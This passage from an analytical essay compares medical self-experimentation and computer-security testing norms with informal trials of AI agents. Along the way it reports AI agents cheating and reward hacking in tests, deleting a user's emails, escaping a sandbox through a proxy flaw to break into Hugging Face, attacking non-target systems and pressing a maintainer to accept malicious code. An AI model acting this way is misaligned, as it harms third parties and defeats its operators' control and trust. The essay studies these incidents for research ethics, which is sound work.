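Cheating, by contrast, shows up more in tests than in user complaints. Some models cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's runs, but reward hacking accounts for only 6.0% of the complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the tests do. Users may also be less likely to notice cheating than deleted emails, because a successful cheat looks like a finished task.

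## Self-experimentation in medicine: results, deaths and rules

Doctors were deliberately infecting themselves in the eighteenth century, so medicine has a far longer record of self-experiments than AI safety does. Historians have counted the cases, and ethicists have argued for decades about whether people who risk only their own bodies need permission. Unlike the agent accidents described so far, some of these experiments killed the experimenter.

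### Counting successes and deaths

The best-known history of self-experimentation in medicine is *Who Goes First?* by Lawrence Altman, a doctor who wrote about medicine for the New York Times. Its publisher, University of California Press, calls it the only complete history of the practice. According to Russell-Einhorn's *Would you participate in your own research?*, Altman proposes that researchers should have to be the first subjects of their own studies, because it is hard to justify asking an outside volunteer to face the risks first.

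The physician Allen Weisse counted documented cases of self-experimentation for a 2012 paper. He discarded 49 cases from before 1800 and analysed 465 from the next two centuries, according to *Self-Experimentation And Its Role In Medical Research* (o957, 2025), a set of notes that quotes the paper. He classed about nine in ten as successes, according to the medical magazine Proto (2017). *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) reports that he identified eight scientists who died as a direct result of their experiments, often from infections. That is 1.7% of the 465 cases.

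Both figures probably make self-experiments look better than they were. A doctor who took a drug and noticed nothing had little reason to publish. One of Weisse's sources was a directory by Arsen Fiks, who asked readers of *Self-Experimenters Sought* to tell him about experiments that they or their colleagues had performed on themselves. Experimenters who had died could not reply, though a colleague might have reported their cases.

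Some deaths from self-experiments may never have been identified as such. *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, a notice from October 1888, describes a Texas doctor who was recording the effects of cocaine on himself when he apparently became manic and shot himself. Without the notice, his death might have looked like an ordinary suicide.

*The relevance to medical science of doctors’ self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) covers only people, nearly all of them doctors, who exposed themselves to infections or tested vaccines against them between 1767 and 2022. It identifies 182 experiments. Its tables list about eleven deaths after 1800, or roughly 6% of the experiments, which is more than Weisse's total for all of medicine.

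Infections are more dangerous than most things doctors have tried on themselves, which explains part of the difference. Some of the eleven deaths are also doubtful. One was the suicide of a student who had given himself syphilis, and another man may have caught his fatal infection by accident. But Brabin and Brabin warn that nobody kept a registry of deaths and that the true number may be higher. Each survey is also a weak check on the other, because both relied on Fiks's directory.

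### What single experiments proved

In 1929 the German doctor Werner Forssmann set out to show that a catheter, a thin tube, could safely reach a living person's heart through a vein. Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists* describes how he numbed his own arm, pushed a catheter 30 cm into the vein, walked two flights of stairs to the X-ray room and then pushed it the rest of the way. The X-ray showed the catheter in his right atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers.

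Forssmann's X-ray proved that the procedure was possible, and nobody had to take his word for it. Shlegeris's transcript has the same advantage. But the X-ray didn't show how risky the procedure was or what it was good for. Forssmann's employer dismissed him for the experiment, according to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*. The procedure attracted little attention until André Cournand and Dickinson Richards refined it, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

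Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, had a harder task because he wanted to establish what caused stomach ulcers. Most doctors in the early 1980s doubted that bacteria played any part. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, without telling his institution, and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. *Scientific Self-Experimentation*, by Yaster, Rockoff and Schwartz, describes the endoscopy that confirmed the inflammation and the antibiotics that cured it.

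Marshall's stomach had been healthy beforehand, so this was good evidence that the bacterium can cause gastritis. It was much weaker evidence about ulcers, because he never developed one. In 1987 Arthur Morris repeated the experiment on himself in New Zealand and stayed infected for three years, which showed that the infection could last far longer than Marshall's brief illness suggested. Trials in ulcer patients settled whether the bacterium causes ulcers, because ulcers came back much less often once antibiotics had cleared it.

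#### Mild and severe outcomes

Pettenkofer's cholera experiment strengthened his mistaken belief that the cholera bacillus could not cause serious disease by itself. He opposed the quarantines that his rival Robert Koch supported. In 1892 he asked one of Koch's colleagues for a culture and drank it himself, refusing his students' offers to drink it for him. He became mildly ill and treated this as support for his theory.

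Brabin and Brabin list other people who did almost the same thing, as well as researchers in Cuba who let mosquitoes that had fed on yellow fever patients bite them.

| Experimenter | Disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Max von Pettenkofer, 1892 | Cholera | Mild illness |
| Rudolf Emmerich, 1892 | Cholera | Severe illness |
| Elie Metchnikoff, 1892 | Cholera | No symptoms |
| Aristides Agramonte, 1900 | Yellow fever | No illness |
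| James Carroll, 1900 | Yellow fever | Severe illness, then recovery |
| Jesse Lazear, 1900 | Yellow fever | Death |

The bacillus might have seemed harmless from Metchnikoff's case alone, but Emmerich became sicker than the patient whose sample he had swallowed. Differences in immunity, which doctors in 1892 understood poorly, probably explain some of this variation.

*Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject*, a self-experiment published in 2014, defends studies of one person by arguing that a single observation can disprove an accepted theory. This holds for theories that allow no exceptions. Pettenkofer's survival refuted the claim that everyone who swallows the bacillus becomes gravely ill, but that claim did not have to be true for Koch to be right about the cause of cholera. Pettenkofer was also partly right, since other factors do affect who falls ill.

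Earlier self-experiments in which the experimenter stayed well had influenced public policy. The French doctor Nicolas Chervin drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's black vomit without falling ill, and his report helped persuade the French Academy to end quarantine laws in 1828. Mosquitoes spread yellow fever, so drinking vomit could not have tested how people catch it. In 1835, Antoine Clot put pus from a plague patient into cuts in his own skin. He also stayed well, and he became an influential opponent of plague quarantines, which England and Australia abolished in 1841. Chervin and Clot risked only their own health in the experiments, but the policies that followed affected the public.

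Vaccine developers made a similar mistake when they relied on their own good health. In the 1930s John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each injected themselves with their own polio vaccines and had nothing worse than local inflammation. Both vaccines later caused polio in some children. Jaime Ferrán survived his own cholera vaccine in 1885 and then gave it to thousands of people, some of whom died because it still contained live bacteria. By the same calculation as for days without an accident, one unharmed person is only enough to rule out a rate of harm above 95%. Adults may also have been immune to polio already, so tests on even hundreds of them could have missed the danger to children, much as Yue's toy inbox misled her.

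#### Carrión and Lazear

In 1885 Daniel Carrión, a medical student in Peru, inoculated himself with blood from a patient with verruga peruana, a disease that produces warts on the skin. He developed Oroya fever, which is far more dangerous, and died. His death showed that the two illnesses had the same cause. If he had stayed well, the experiment would have settled very little. Maxime Kuczyński-Godard, a doctor in Peru, repeated the experiment in 1937, caught Oroya fever and survived.

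Even at the time, some doctors thought such risks were wrong. *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, an 1886 editorial, calls a man who inoculates himself with an unknown disease "a fool, albeit a noble one", and argues that people have no more right to gamble with their own lives than with their neighbours'.

Lazear belonged to the US Army's yellow fever commission in Cuba, led by Walter Reed. His death and Carroll's illness supported the theory that mosquitoes carry the disease, but the commission still needed controlled experiments on volunteers to establish it. Reed believed that sharing the risk was the best justification for experimenting on other people, though he never exposed himself. In 1901 Clara Maass, a nurse who had volunteered for further mosquito bites, also died. Her death caused a public outcry, and the experiments on people stopped.

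### The Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki

Reed's experiments help explain an odd exception in the Nuremberg Code, the ten principles for human experiments that American judges issued in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors. Article 5 prohibits experiments when there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

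Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces the exception to the prosecution's worry that the defence could point out that the US government had knowingly risked people's lives in the yellow fever experiments in Cuba. Two doctors who advised the prosecution, Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, suggested wording that explicitly mentioned those experiments. The defence did raise them when cross-examining Ivy, but he said he could not remember the details.

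Annas, a professor of health law, thinks the judges should have left the exception out. In his view, being willing to die doesn't give doctors the right to endanger someone else. Taking part in an experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it ethical.

Annas is much more relaxed about people who experiment only on themselves. He calls this "self indulgence" rather than research, and says ethics committees need not review it. One of his examples is Groves, a doctor who compared two bicycles on his commute and wrote up the results for a medical journal. Annas thinks Groves was choosing a bicycle, and that writing it up as a journal article did not make it research. He is stricter about three Danish doctors who tested whether alcohol can enter the body through the feet. Although the risk seemed negligible, he thinks a committee should have confirmed that the plan was safe, because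 more than one person took part and a small change, such as trying the eyes instead, could have made it dangerous.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, requires a committee to approve research on people in advance. It does not mention self-experiments, and readers disagree about whether they need approval. Brabin and Brabin take the requirement to cover researchers who are their own subjects. *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* takes the omission to mean that such researchers are free to proceed, and its author did so without a committee's approval.

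### American research rules

US federal rules on human research treat researchers who experiment on themselves like any other subject. Universities enforce these rules through institutional review boards, committees that must approve a study before it starts. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005) tells staff to consider themselves human subjects and to apply to the board first, partly to protect them from risks they might take "in the excitement of generating new knowledge". Johns Hopkins Medicine's *111.9 Organization Policy on Investigators as Study Participants* (2025) says that self-experimentation is "generally discouraged" and that any request needs a specific justification.

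Oregon State University's *What if I want to enroll in my own research study?* adds that review lets a neutral person question whether the data are credible. Credibility is a concern even when the researcher is in no danger.

The limits of these rules are still disputed. Chris Buck, who blogs as cbuck, writes that an ethics committee refused to let him test a "vaccine beer" on himself. He drank it at home, and the committee called this unauthorised human research. Buck replies that the federal rules were never meant to interfere with how people look after their own health. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, argue more broadly that review boards have entered an era of "hyper-protectionism", in which they harm science far more than they benefit subjects.

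Buck and his committee disagree mainly about what counts as research. Federal rules define it as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and someone who drinks a home-made vaccine may want both to protect themselves and to learn whether it works. The rules also apply mainly to work that the federal government funds or conducts, although many universities extend them to everything their staff do.

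### Beata Halassy's treatment of her own cancer

Halassy, a Croatian virologist, had already had a mastectomy and chemotherapy when her breast cancer came back. By 2020 a tumour had grown into her chest muscle. She told her oncologist that she would inject it with viruses, a treatment still in trials. The oncologist agreed to monitor her and to treat her conventionally if the injections went badly.

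Halassy prepared both viruses, a measles strain used in vaccines and vesicular stomatitis virus, in her own laboratory. The second usually causes nothing worse than flu-like symptoms in people. *An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tumour shrank within two months and no longer invaded the muscle or skin, so surgeons could remove it. Halassy then took the cancer drug trastuzumab for a year. She was free of cancer 45 months after the operation.

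The shrinkage is the most useful part of this evidence, because it came before the surgery and the trastuzumab. The long remission followed all three treatments, so it can't show how much the viruses contributed. Forčić and colleagues, who include Halassy, conclude that the case should encourage formal trials.

Halassy's report was rejected 13 times before the journal *Vaccines* published it, according to *scientist finds cure to her own cancer through self experimentation* in the student newspaper Redbrick. Her institutional board had decided that the report needed no ethics review because it described a self-experiment. The main worry about publishing it was that other patients might copy her and delay treatments known to work.

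Pugh and colleagues distinguish whether Halassy was entitled to treat herself from whether a journal should publish the result. They think people should generally be free to take risks that fall only on themselves. But publication affects readers, so they think a journal should still ask whether the experiment respected the values of research ethics, even if no board approved it beforehand. Their tests are how well the person understood the risk, whether the risk was reasonable, and whether the experiment endangered others.

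They conclude that the report passes. Halassy understood viruses well and had few other options, and she could have lost the chance to benefit if she had waited for more research. They have a reservation about her use of research-grade viruses instead of the purer clinical grade, a choice the report does not explain. Living viruses can also spread to people nearby, but these two had good safety records, and careful handling can reduce the danger.

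They point out that any small study of a new treatment could tempt patients to imitate it, whoever the subject was. The report includes a warning that treating oneself with viruses should not be the first approach to cancer, which seems a good reason to publish it. Newspapers were likely to cover a scientist who had treated her own cancer anyway, and readers needed the paper to learn that she had also had surgery and a year of drug treatment. *Self-Experiment Rebooted* (2026) is more critical of such stories. It argues that a heroic version of medical history distorts the debate, and that the methodological problems that led doctors to give up self-experiments remain.

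### Consent, pressure and bias

Supporters of self-experiments argue that nobody can give better-informed consent than the person who designed the study. Marshall probably knew more about the likely effects of his drink than the doctors who doubted him. But knowledge does not guarantee good judgement, and Johns Hopkins has reason to worry that excitement may affect it. *Citizen Health Science* adds that self-experimenters have often struggled to decide how far to go. Amateurs may also know much less than Marshall did.

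Altman argues on grounds of fairness that researchers should go first. The virologist Tom Rivers said more bluntly that he would tell anyone who offered him an untested vaccine to go to hell unless they had taken it themselves (quoted by o957 from Weisse's paper). Developers who take their own vaccine give evidence of their sincerity and may discover a very common side effect, but, as Kolmer and Brodie found, this is poor evidence that the vaccine is safe for anyone else.

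Self-experiments can also save time. Marshall could test himself without recruiting anyone, and Halassy's tumour was growing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a group of scientists called RaDVaC made a nasal vaccine and took it themselves. Pugh and colleagues note the concern that a weak home-made vaccine could give its users false reassurance and undermine public health measures. Speed is therefore most valuable when failure would be obvious, as with Forssmann's catheter, and less valuable when people can wrongly believe they are protected.

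Colleagues and relatives can find it hard to refuse when a researcher involves them in self-experimentation. Weisse found that people expected vaccine developers to inoculate their families and colleagues as well as themselves. The wife of the Russian bacteriologist Nikolai Gamaleia took part in his cholera vaccine tests. At a 2004 meeting at Harvard, researchers and review board members discussed the relationship between junior and senior investigators (Harvard Gazette, 2004). A senior researcher who goes first may intend to reassure a junior colleague but leave them feeling unable to say no.

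Bias affects even someone working alone. The Scientist's *Wishful Thinking And The Fallacy Of Single-Subject Experimentation* claims that self-observation depends heavily on the subject's mood and "yesterday's diet", and that the results of all studies of one person are bound to be wrong. The second claim is too strong, since Forssmann's X-ray did not depend on his mood. The criticism is much more convincing when the result is a feeling, such as having more energy, and the subject hopes for a particular answer.

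### How far the comparison with agents holds

Safety researchers who try agents share many of these doctors' motives. The Scientist's *Testing The Most Curious Subject* lists belief in a hypothesis, curiosity, convenience, ethics and desperation as reasons for self-experimentation. Curiosity and convenience are enough to explain most trials of an email assistant.

Bias affects agent trials a little differently from medical self-experiments. A doctor who drinks a culture has to judge symptoms that nobody else can feel, whereas an agent's log records its commands regardless of what the researcher hopes to see. But the researcher still decides how much freedom to give the agent, when to stop it and which runs to describe in public. The researcher can also misread a complete log, as Pettenkofer misread his own illness.

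Imitation is probably a bigger concern with agents than in medicine. Few patients could grow Halassy's viruses, but anyone can install OpenClaw in an evening or turn off Claude Code's permission prompts with one setting. A safety researcher who describes doing so without trouble may persuade readers that an expert has judged it safe. An accident report could discourage imitation, unless readers treat the accident as a joke.

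Altman's case for going first is weaker for AI agents that are already in use. Marshall and Forssmann took risks before any patient had to. Many people were already using OpenClaw when Yue gave it access to her inbox, so she was not protecting later users. A researcher who tries an unreleased agent before colleagues do has a better claim to be going first.

The comparison is weakest on who bears the risk. When Forssmann put a catheter into his own heart, he risked only his own life. An AI agent can also harm people other than its operator, and the operator can't consent for them. It might reveal a friend's medical news or waste a stranger's time. These people may even face more danger than the operator, who can restore a deleted folder from a backup but can't undo the disclosure of a private message.

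Deliberate infection is a closer medical parallel. Someone who deliberately catches a contagious disease can pass it to others, so their own consent is not enough. One of Halassy's viruses already had a long safety record in children's vaccines, and people knew how to prevent the viruses from spreading. Both facts mattered a good deal, and a researcher trying an AI agent often has no equivalent of either. A new version may behave differently from the last one, and the agent can reach people far outside the operator's home within seconds.

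Even this parallel is imperfect. An agent can look up a particular person and write to them by name, as Claude Opus did with Rob Pike, whereas a virus can't choose whom it infects. But an operator can usually stop an agent by killing its processes, and doctors have no equivalent way to stop an infection. Researchers can also try an agent on an invented mailbox, while medical self-experimenters often had no good substitute for their own bodies. Halassy, for example, could treat only the tumour she had.

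American research rules probably wouldn't cover most informal self-experiments with agents. A researcher who installs an assistant to tidy their inbox and later posts about the result is doing much the same thing as Groves did with his bicycles. Many safety researchers also work for companies or nonprofits, where the federal rules often don't apply. Annas was for leaving Groves alone because nobody else was a subject. That reasoning applies when Shlegeris's agent breaks a desktop computer, but not when an agent can read and answer other people's email.

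## Testing and disclosure in computer security

Computer security researchers had to deal with risks to outsiders long before AI agents existed. They often experiment informally on their own equipment, and McGraw, a software security specialist, describes "a very long tradition of hacking your own stuff" in *Hacking Yourself* (2020). Some of their tests have affected strangers. Since the late 1980s, the field has developed rules about where to test, whom to tell about a flaw and when to publish it.

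### An insulin pump and a pacemaker

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, examined his own insulin pump and blood-sugar monitor. According to *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking* (Robertson, 2011), he found flaws that could let an attacker control a pump remotely and alter a monitor's readings. When he presented the work at the Black Hat security conference on 4 August 2011, he withheld the maker's name and his exact technique.

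Three weeks later Radcliffe named the company, Medtronic. In *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, Robertson (2011) reports his explanation that the Department of Homeland Security had put him in touch with Medtronic, which then ignored his calls and emails. Its public relations department wrote to him only after a reporter asked. Medtronic called the risk of tampering "extremely low". It had also advised worried patients to turn off the pump's wireless function, but Radcliffe said nobody could turn off the part he had exploited.

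Radcliffe told patients to keep using their pumps, because the attack was hard to carry out. Press coverage was more alarming. Scott Hanselman, a programmer who also has diabetes, accused journalists of scaremongering in *Facts vs. Journalistic Fear mongering* (2011). He later added an email exchange in which Radcliffe objected to parts of the post.

Two members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to look into wireless medical devices. In 2012 the office recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, pay more attention to deliberate attacks. Medtronic recalled several older pumps in 2019 because it could not adequately fix their wireless weaknesses with an update. Radcliffe had meanwhile switched brands. When he found that another pump, the Animas Ping, lost its dosing history after a battery change, he reported the problem directly to the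 FDA, according to the trade publication MD+DI. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, replied that it had designed the pump that way.

Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher, received a pacemaker after she collapsed at home. She learned from its manual that it had two wireless connections. Vice's *Why we should worry about hackable hearts* reports that she had not tested the implant in her body, although some headlines said she had hacked her own pacemaker. The project she started in 2015 at the research institute SINTEF examined the equipment used with Biotronik pacemakers, mainly the "programmer" that doctors use to adjust them and a home unit that sends patients' data to the company.

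SINTEF's *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020) reports that the programmer ran outdated software and that every programmer of the same type used the same key to encrypt patients' data. The students who examined the programmer made a virtual copy so they could experiment without breaking the real device. The home unit had five weaknesses that could expose login details or medical data. None of them let an attacker change how a pacemaker worked, and SINTEF agreed with Biotronik that harm to patients was very unlikely.

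SINTEF sent its report to Biotronik in October 2019, received a response in April 2020 and published its findings in June, after discussions with American and German authorities. Biotronik decided not to issue a security update for the home unit, according to *BIOTRONIK CardioMessenger II*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The company had stopped selling that model and relied on other controls to reduce the risk. SINTEF says the findings led to improvements in the newest version.

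Soon after her operation, Moe became exhausted climbing the stairs of a London Underground station. BBC's *Could hackers break my heart via my pacemaker?* reports that lengthy investigations traced this to the machine doctors used to adjust her pacemaker. The machine's screen showed different settings from those in the implant. No attacker was involved, and Moe told the BBC that she feared programming mistakes more than hackers.

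### Tests that endangered or used other people

#### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show that network security was poor and did not intend any damage. The program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but an administrator could fake the answer, so Morris made the program install another copy one time in seven even if the computer reported having one.

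Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would contact the same computer. The copies piled up until machines slowed down or crashed. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help much.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. He argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause damage. The court upheld the conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he had meant to get into the computers. Soon after the outbreak, the US military's research agency set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies. The centre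 later became one of the main places to report software flaws.

#### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while Andy Greenberg, a journalist for Wired, drove it at 70 miles per hour near St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the demonstration but did not know exactly what they would do. Miller and Valasek cut power from the engine to the wheels on a stretch of road with no hard shoulder, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl with a lorry approaching from behind.

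Miller and Valasek had been sharing their research with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for almost nine months, and the company had released a fix days before Wired's article. Owners had to install the fix themselves or visit a dealer. Within a few days of the article, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

The publicity probably sped up the recall. Two years earlier, carmakers had played down a demonstration by the same researchers because their laptops were plugged into the car. But the researchers could have proved that the attack worked wirelessly without using a public road. They disabled the Jeep's brakes in an empty car park, which showed a more frightening failure without endangering other drivers. Greenberg could accept the risk of the road test only for himself, not for the lorry driver.

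#### Flawed patches for Linux

Volunteers and company employees maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send the maintainers deliberately flawed patches, or proposed changes, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits".

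University of Minnesota researchers sent five Linux kernel patches from two invented accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was a genuine fix sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to be harmful but turned out to be correct. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers rejected them all, though not always because they had noticed the bug. A later review found that none of the flawed code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

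The researchers did not ask the university's ethics board for approval beforehand, because they did not think they were doing research on people. The board later agreed and exempted the project. The researchers argued that they were studying the process of reviewing patches and collected no personal information. But the reviewers were people, and the researchers had deceived them and taken up their time.

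The main conflict came in April 2021, over a different batch of patches. These were poor-quality submissions from another project at the university, which used software to look for bugs. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* describes the two projects as separate, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment. He called on colleagues to stop accepting the university's patches and to re-examine its earlier ones, of which there were nearly 400 since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. The Linux Foundation's advisory board soon concluded that the recent patches appeared to have been sent in good faith.

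The foundation asked the researchers to identify every deliberately flawed patch and withdraw their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. The department apologised again for the "inappropriately designed" project in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the advisory board recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them, and proposed working with researchers on a guide to good practice.

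The three bad patches did little harm to Linux itself. Most of the harm came from the loss of trust, since maintainers had to recheck hundreds of patches and other people at the university temporarily could not contribute.

### Rules for testing and publishing

People who study malicious software now normally run it in an isolated laboratory, on machines with no route to the internet. They often add imitation servers so that the program behaves as if it were online. In such a laboratory, Morris might well have seen copies of his worm piling up before they reached anyone else's computer.

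A single flaw can defeat this kind of isolation. In July 2026 OpenAI tested models' hacking skills in a sandbox whose only outside link was a proxy, a program that passes requests to the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how the models found a flaw in the proxy and got out. Two days later they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where they took about 17,000 actions.

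*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing once the flaw is fixed or a set time has passed. It is a compromise between the older practices of publishing everything at once, which gave attackers a head start, and waiting for the maker's permission, which might never come. Radcliffe's experience shows why researchers want a deadline.

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. It gives the software's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker does so, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If not, it publishes them at 90 days, although a maker that has almost finished can get up to 14 more. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days. In July 2025 the team also began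 announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects, without giving details that would help an attacker.

SINTEF waited about eight months before disclosing, much longer than Project Zero would have. The wait was reasonable because the risk of harm was low and a hasty announcement might have frightened patients into giving up a useful medical device.

*Bug bounties* are rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. The companies list the websites and products that researchers may test, and usually forbid them to disrupt a service or look at other people's data. Many companies promise not to sue anyone who follows these rules. Testers therefore have permission before they start. The Minnesota researchers could have sought permission from senior kernel maintainers without warning every reviewer.

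The Menlo Report, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, deals with research that affects people through computers. It adapts three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind American rules on medical research, and adds a fourth:

- Respect for persons requires informed consent where possible, and consideration for people whom the research affects even if it does not target them.
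- Beneficence requires researchers to identify possible harms, reduce them and weigh them against the benefits.
- Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly and share out the burdens and benefits of the work.
- Respect for law and public interest requires them to check the law, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences.

The Minnesota project began several years after the Menlo Report was published. The ethics board that reviewed the project decided that it was not research on human subjects, which was defensible under the federal definition. The Menlo Report's approach starts with identifying who could be harmed, and that clearly included the maintainers.

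### Legal protection for good-faith research

Even careful testing can break hacking laws, which often depend on whether someone had permission to use a computer. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must meet three conditions:

- They access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
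- They work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public.
- They use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

Someone who finds flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, whatever they call the work. The definition comes from copyright policy. A separate copyright exemption has let independent researchers examine the software in medical devices and cars since 2016. The Parallax's *Living on the edge of heartbreak* describes medical device research before 2016 as a legal grey area.

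The 2022 policy is an instruction to prosecutors and did not change the law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) says the policy creates no new rights and that people who suffer significant losses can still sue under the Act. The policy also does not affect state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. It cannot bind foreign prosecutors, so an American researcher who accesses a server in London may be subject to British law.

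Portugal added a protection for security researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. To qualify, researchers must do only what is necessary to find a flaw, and must not disrupt services or use phishing, stolen passwords or malware. They must also delete any data within ten days of the flaw being fixed, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*.

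Britain's plans are much narrower. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026 that the proposed defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop when they found a weakness, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, would qualify, and they would have to carry out the tests personally. The plans don't address whether a test by an AI agent would count.

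#### When an agent does the hacking

American law has not adapted to agents either. The presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026) told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. It did not change what counts as a crime, and it contains no exception for research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills it reviewed would protect AI-assisted security research.

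Lawyers disagree about whether an operator commits a crime if an agent breaks into a system without being asked to. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit and helped shape its policy on researchers, would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI, replies that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do.

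Cohen and colleagues think that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the internet could count as recklessness. They cite the Morris ruling, since his worm also spread without further direction from him. But the provision they rely on applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, so the ruling fits an operator who orders a break-in much better than a researcher who asks an agent to tidy an inbox and finds that it accessed other computers without being told to.

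That researcher could also have trouble claiming the protection for good-faith research. Someone who installed an agent to save time did not act "solely" to test security, and giving an agent unrestricted access to a personal account is hard to describe as designed to avoid harm. Prosecutors are unlikely to take an interest in an agent that sent an embarrassing email to a stranger, but they might if it used somebody else's password.

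### Applying these rules to agents

#### Owning the computer is not enough

The rule "test only what you own" works well for an insulin pump. Radcliffe could experiment on his own pump without affecting anyone else's because he chose which device to send commands to. An agent chooses many of its own actions, which may affect other people's data. Yue was entitled to give an agent access to her inbox, but the people who had written to her had no say in that decision.

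The Jeep case had already shown the weakness of this rule, because Miller and Valasek used their own car and still endangered other drivers. Tests of agents should be judged by whether everyone they could seriously affect has agreed. If some people haven't, the researcher needs to cut off the agent's access to them or use invented data, much as SINTEF's students worked on a copy of the programmer.

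A bug bounty's list of permitted targets also works less well for AI agents than for human testers, who risk losing the reward and facing a lawsuit if they ignore it. Agents face neither risk, and in AISI's cheating tests some attacked systems that were not their targets. An operator can still use a written list to show an agent what is permitted, but blocking network access to everything else is more reliable.

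The Minnesota case is the closest parallel to the AI Village emails. In both, people studying something else took up strangers' time without asking. A researcher trying out an agent can easily think of the agent as the only subject and overlook the people affected, as the ethics board did. An agent can also repeat what the Minnesota researchers did, even when nobody plans it. In AISI's test, one pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code.

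#### Flaws that come and go

Coordinated disclosure works best when the maker can reproduce the flaw. A good report lists steps that trigger it every time, or almost every time, and the maker can repeat them after the fix to check that it worked. Agent failures are often less consistent, so a maker who tries the same task ten times may see nothing wrong and reasonably close the report.

Checking a fix is harder still, because it can take hundreds of clean runs to show that a failure has become rare. A 90-day deadline leaves plenty of time for those runs, but the researcher and the agent's maker would first have to agree on what failure rate counts as fixed.

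It may also be unclear who should fix the problem. Biotronik made the pacemaker, the programmer and the home unit, so SINTEF knew whom to tell. In Yue's case, OpenClaw's developers, the company that trained the model or Yue herself might need to fix the problem, depending on which explanation is right. Shlegeris had written his own harness, so only he could repair it.

Moe's doctors had a similar difficulty, since her symptoms could have come from her heart, the implant or the machine that adjusted it. They could at least compare the settings on the machine's screen with those in the implant. Researchers can do the equivalent for an agent by comparing the operator's instructions with the exact text that reached the model, but only if the harness saves that text.

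Even a maker who accepts responsibility may have no simple way to fix a flaw. A company can retrain a model, but this may change its behaviour in other ways. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, just as nobody could update Moe's implant without surgery.

#### When to keep a failure secret

Security researchers delay publication to keep a flaw from attackers until users have a fix. That reasoning applies to a new method of prompt injection, which a stranger could use against anyone with an email assistant. It applies much less to an agent that forgets an instruction by itself, because an attacker gains little from knowing about such accidents, and other operators can protect themselves immediately by limiting what the agent can delete. So Yue was right not to wait 90 days before telling people what happened to her inbox.

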